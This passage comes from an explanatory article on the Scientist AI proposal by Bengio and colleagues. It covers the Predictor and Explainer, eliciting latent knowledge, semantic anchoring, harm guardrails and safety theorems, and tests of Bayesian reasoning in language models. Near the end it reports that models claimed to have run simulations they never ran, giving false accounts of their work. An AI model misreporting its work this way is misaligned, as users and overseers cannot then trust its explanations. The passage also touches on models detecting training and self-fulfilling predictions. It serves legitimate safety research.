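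Nobody can compute the exact posterior, because that would mean summing over all the causal models and unmentioned variables. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests approximating it with generative flow networks, which would learn to produce candidate theories in proportion to each theory's prior multiplied by how well it predicts the data. The 2026 paper requires a training objective that only the posterior minimises, but leaves the choice of objective open.

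### A worked query with two proposed statements

A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that bear on a question and can arrange them in a chain or a causal graph. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages its answer over the possibilities.

Suppose a patient writes "I don't smoke" on a form, and a doctor asks how likely the patient is to be breathless. The Explainer proposes "the patient doesn't smoke" and "the patient has bronchitis". It must include the first because Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a source makes a claim, one of the proposed statements is that the claim is true.

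The Predictor then has to estimate whether the patient's claim is true. Let half of all patients smoke, as in the chest clinic, and suppose that 80% of non-smokers and 20% of smokers would write this sentence. The probability that the patient doesn't smoke is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The chest clinic's figures supply the other probabilities:

| Doesn't smoke | Has bronchitis | Probability of both values | Chance of breathlessness | Product |
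|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.192 |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.062 |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.097 |
| false | false | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.013 |

The products add up to 0.36. A system that treated the patient's sentence as a fact would answer 0.32.

Two statements have four combinations of truth values, but 20 have more than a million. The system would therefore draw truth values at random according to the Predictor's probabilities, note the chance of breathlessness for each draw, and average the results. In this example, 100 draws would typically give an answer within about 0.03 of 0.36.

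If a blood test shows that the patient smokes, the doctor can add this to the context, and the answer rises to 0.55. The new fact counts as evidence, so it also changes the probabilities of its causes, whereas a correction in most of the graph bottlenecks leaves the causes unchanged.

### Answers that skip the Explainer

The Predictor can also return 0.36 directly, without using the Explainer. The answer then doesn't depend on any named statements in between, so the graph isn't a bottleneck. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that the direct answer, though often more precise, "will generally remain uninterpretable". It compares this to a physicist who can judge how water will flow but can't put the judgement into words.

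The proposed remedy is to let users question any part of an explanation. The doctor could ask why the patient's claim has a probability of 0.8, and the Explainer would generate further statements about how truthfully patients fill in forms. But an opaque network computes the probabilities in each new answer from the whole context, so they can hide reasoning just as the value for "overall creditworthiness" did.

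The proposed graph may also be wrong. Language models often add false edges to large graphs, and averaging over several graphs helps only if some of them are good.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. A network may infer something from its data that people don't know, yet answer questions as a person would.

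Suppose a network learns to diagnose scans from answers supplied by doctors. It could learn to report what it has inferred about the patient, or to predict what a doctor would say. If the doctors were right about every training scan, both strategies would score equally well. They differ only on scans that mislead doctors, where the second strategy repeats the doctors' mistake even if the network's internal activity contains the correct diagnosis.

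With contextualisation, each of the two strategies corresponds to a different query. A user can ask for the probability that "a doctor would say the patient has cancer" or that "the patient has cancer". This helps only if the answer to the second query reflects what the network has inferred, rather than being another prediction of the doctor's opinion.

The words "the patient has cancer" appear in records of what doctors said and also name the statement-variable. Bengio and colleagues expect this shared wording to help the network apply what it learns from one use to the other. The truth of each claim must also be among the possible explanations for why somebody made it, which trains the network to estimate truth even in subjects where nearly all the records are claims.

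They also argue that training would penalise empty explanations. The chance of breathlessness is the same whether or not an irrelevant statement, such as "the clinic is on a street corner", is true, so proposing that statement doesn't improve the prediction. If the Predictor's direct answer were 0.90 but averaging over the proposed statements gave 0.36, the two answers would contradict each other, which training is meant to prevent.

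These checks are better at detecting explanations that don't support the answer than false explanations that do. If the Predictor wrongly gave bronchitis a probability of 0.95 for smokers and non-smokers alike, the average in the worked example would be 0.77, and a direct answer of 0.77 would match it. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would penalise this as a departure from the posterior. But nobody can calculate the posterior to compare, so in practice the error would show up only if other records constrained the probability of bronchitis.

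They acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem. A network's internal activity may contain information that no statement can express, so the Explainer can't reveal it. They argue that this is tolerable because a hidden process could cause serious harm only by producing many coordinated errors, which they expect to be very rare.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described the guarantee he hopes for as one-sided. He treats an answer as "true" if the probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" if it is in between. An "unknown" may hide information the network could have provided, but with enough data and computation a confident answer should be trustworthy. A guardrail can handle this by blocking any action whose safety is unknown.

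Future harm is uncertain even for an ideal reasoner, so the statement "this action will cause harm" will rarely get a confident answer. Bengio would instead ask whether the posterior probability of harm is below a limit such as 1%. That question has a definite answer because the prior and the data determine the posterior probability.

### How a statement gets its meaning

In an ordinary concept bottleneck, "smoker" gets its meaning from examples of patients recorded as smokers or non-smokers. Most statement-variables have no such examples. Bengio and colleagues expect these variables to get their meaning through "semantic anchoring", that is, from everything the variables help to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims by different sources.

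Suppose 100 articles describe a drug as safe, but blood tests show that it damages the liver. If the variable labelled "the drug is safe" meant "writers call the drug safe", it would predict the articles well but the blood tests badly. A variable that tracked the drug's actual effects could explain the blood tests, with the articles explained by a further statement that the writers all relied on one company's report.

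The argument depends on two assumptions. The first, factual latent dominance, is that the causal models with the highest posterior probability will typically rely on facts about the world and not only on facts about what people said. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact can explain reports by many people in many languages, so a theory that includes the fact is shorter than one that explains each report separately.

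The second, adequate natural-language semantics, holds that with enough data and computation, the Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended meaning of a statement. The probability of an ambiguous statement should reflect the uncertainty between its readings. This is safer than silently choosing one reading, although the resulting average may be wrong for every reading, as it would be for "raise total cholesterol to 200".

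The first assumption is doubtful where measurements are scarce. People write what they believe, so their beliefs cause their sentences more directly than the facts described do. A variable that meant "most experts believe the drug is safe" could explain reports in many languages, just as one that meant "the drug is safe" could. Blood tests can distinguish these two meanings, but no instrument measures whether the company intended to mislead its customers. Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable, and a guardrail would often need to estimate them.

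When a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of these variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the variables' meanings match those an ordinary language model would give them.

The 2026 paper proposes more specific tests:

- compare the answers to "X is true" and "someone said X" for the same X
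- check that paraphrases and translations get the same probability
- check that contradictory statements don't both get high probabilities, and that a statement gets no higher a probability than anything it implies
- repeat the tests in subjects where almost all the training records are claims
- read samples of the Explainer's proposals.

A variable labeled "X is true" that has come to mean "experts believe X" could pass many of these tests, because experts also believe the paraphrases of X and reject its opposite. The most informative cases would be those where experts were wrong and we know which measurements corrected them. A researcher could leave the experts' later corrections out of the training data, keep the measurements, and see whether the model's prediction for "X is true" matches the measurements or the old opinion.

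### What the proofs establish

Bengio and colleagues prove several results, but the results depend on assumptions that they support only with informal arguments.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior does not change if we swap future outcomes that the prior treats alike | Proved |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare as training continues | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask |
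| For statements that follow from the data, the Predictor's "true", "false" and "unknown" answers approach those of the posterior | Proved, if the data are informative enough and training reaches its target |
| The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor has an upper bound | Proved, if training can't greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors |
| That upper bound is small | Argued informally |
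| Facts, and not only reports of claims, are central to the best explanations | Assumed |
| Statements keep their intended meanings | Assumed |

The first result concerns self-fulfilling predictions, such as LawZero's example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to be proved right. The designers want to remove any such incentive, so training must not reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still estimate those consequences when asked.

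For the second result, suppose an answer counts as overconfident if the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 while the posterior gives it less than 0.90. The share of such answers shrinks towards zero with more training, though rare questions can still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training. This makes the Predictor faithful to the posterior, but the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

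The fourth result is the main safety theorem. It concerns a Predictor that also acts as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer would carry a 30% chance of harm. If the chance were 1% without the answer, the increase in log-odds would be

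ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 3.7

The system withholds the answer if this increase reaches a chosen limit. A Predictor is dangerous if it underestimates the harm so much that the total risk still rises too far despite this guardrail.

To bound the chance of getting such a Predictor, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by the size of their overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The theorem is

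chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and they describe the theorem as simple algebra once C is assumed.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many errors in the same direction. In their illustration, a guardrail has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before a chatbot causes widespread psychological harm. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

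Assuming that errors are independent is unreliable here because they can share a cause. If the label "psychological harm" drifted to mean "harm the user complains about", the guardrail could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of one mistake about meaning. If one Predictor in 100 made that mistake, R would be about 0.01. Bengio and colleagues reply that such drift would usually conflict with paraphrases and other related statements, and that training penalises these conflicts. The safety argument therefore relies on semantic anchoring as well.

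They suggest training many Predictors and searching each error group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

### Learning causes without acting

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, objects that a system can't learn causes from data alone. The same correlations can fit several causal models, and people and AI agents tell these models apart by acting on the world. A system that only reads would be limited to what its data happened to show.

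The objection is correct about passive observations, as the two graphs of smoking and bronchitis show. But the records of a clinical trial contain the results of an intervention, whoever carried it out. One reader of the post also replied that causes usually come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system limited to causes people have already described would be an index of knowledge rather than a scientist.

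*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes getting new causal knowledge from experiments that the system suggests and people carry out. The system would favour the experiments expected to most reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. If the two directions of the smoking edge are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. More patient records would remove none of it, but a large trial that treats bronchitis could remove nearly all of it, because the two graphs predict different shares of smokers among the treated patients.

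This answers the claim that the system itself must act, but it doesn't show that having people carry out the experiments would be efficient. They would work more slowly than an AI agent that controlled its own laboratory or simulation, and a separate guardrail would have to screen the suggested experiments for danger.

### Cost and competitiveness

The worked query needs seven probabilities from the Predictor (one for smoking, two for bronchitis and four for breathlessness), whereas a direct answer needs one. With 20 proposed statements and 100 random draws, the system could need 2,100 probabilities. The guardrail adds at least two more queries for each answer it checks.

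Training is also expensive. The long-term plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, because a language model that has learned to imitate people may have adopted their goals. As a stopgap, the 2025 paper proposes adapting an existing language model to explain what could go wrong with a request.

The same paper argues that learning causal models first could reduce how much real data is needed. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. A program can use the rules to generate as many practice games as it needs, and Scientist AI would similarly generate practice cases from its causal models. However, the rules of Go are known and complete, while a medical causal model may be wrong, in which case the cases it generates will repeat its mistakes. The paper acknowledges that this approach has generally worked less well when a system had to learn the rules.

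*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that LawZero will always be behind laboratories whose systems can explore. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor loses no predictive ability in principle. One could recover a language model's next-word probabilities from it by asking it how likely a given word is to come next in a text. Ordinary programs outside the Predictor could also search databases, run code and pass the results back as new context. Bengio and colleagues haven't tested whether a trained Predictor would match a language model that uses similar compute.

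Falling behind the leading agents would weaken the safety case for the Predictor as well as the business case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. A Predictor that was several years behind would not meet that condition, even if its answers were completely honest.

### Tests of Bayesian inference in ordinary language models

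The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page describes a related experiment in which researchers disturbed language models' internal activity for one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was. This is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but not to whether statement-variables keep their meanings.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested a skill that Scientist AI would need, which is updating probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. They used ordinary language models. In one test, called ProteinWorld, a model has to identify an invented protein from eight possibilities by choosing among six experiments. The prompt supplies the prior and every probability needed to interpret the results, so a program can calculate the correct posterior p and compare it with the model's answer q:

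KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The result is 0 when the model's probabilities match the correct ones. If the correct probabilities for two proteins are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model answers 0.5 for each, the result is 0.37.

When the models had to answer immediately, they ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to a divergence of 0 on the easier version, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner. They also improved at a game of twenty questions about animals, which tested whether a model's updates were consistent with its own probabilities.

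On a harder version, the posterior has no exact formula and has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but its errors were large without a tool to run a simulation. In this setting, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run, so their written explanations of how they got the answer were false. Once Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

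These results suggest that the calculations needn't be an obstacle for Scientist AI. However, ProteinWorld makes the task easier by supplying all the probabilities, which Scientist AI would have to learn from measurements and from records of what people said.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for related future events were consistent. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. When asked about such events in separate chats, the models gave contradictory probabilities in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

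The separate chats are closer to how the Predictor would work, since it keeps no memory between queries. The Predictor's training is meant to make its separate answers agree, which these models' training may not have done. Filbry and colleagues recommend a different solution for AI systems that do science, in which the system keeps an explicit record of its current probabilities that carries over between conversations and that people can inspect.
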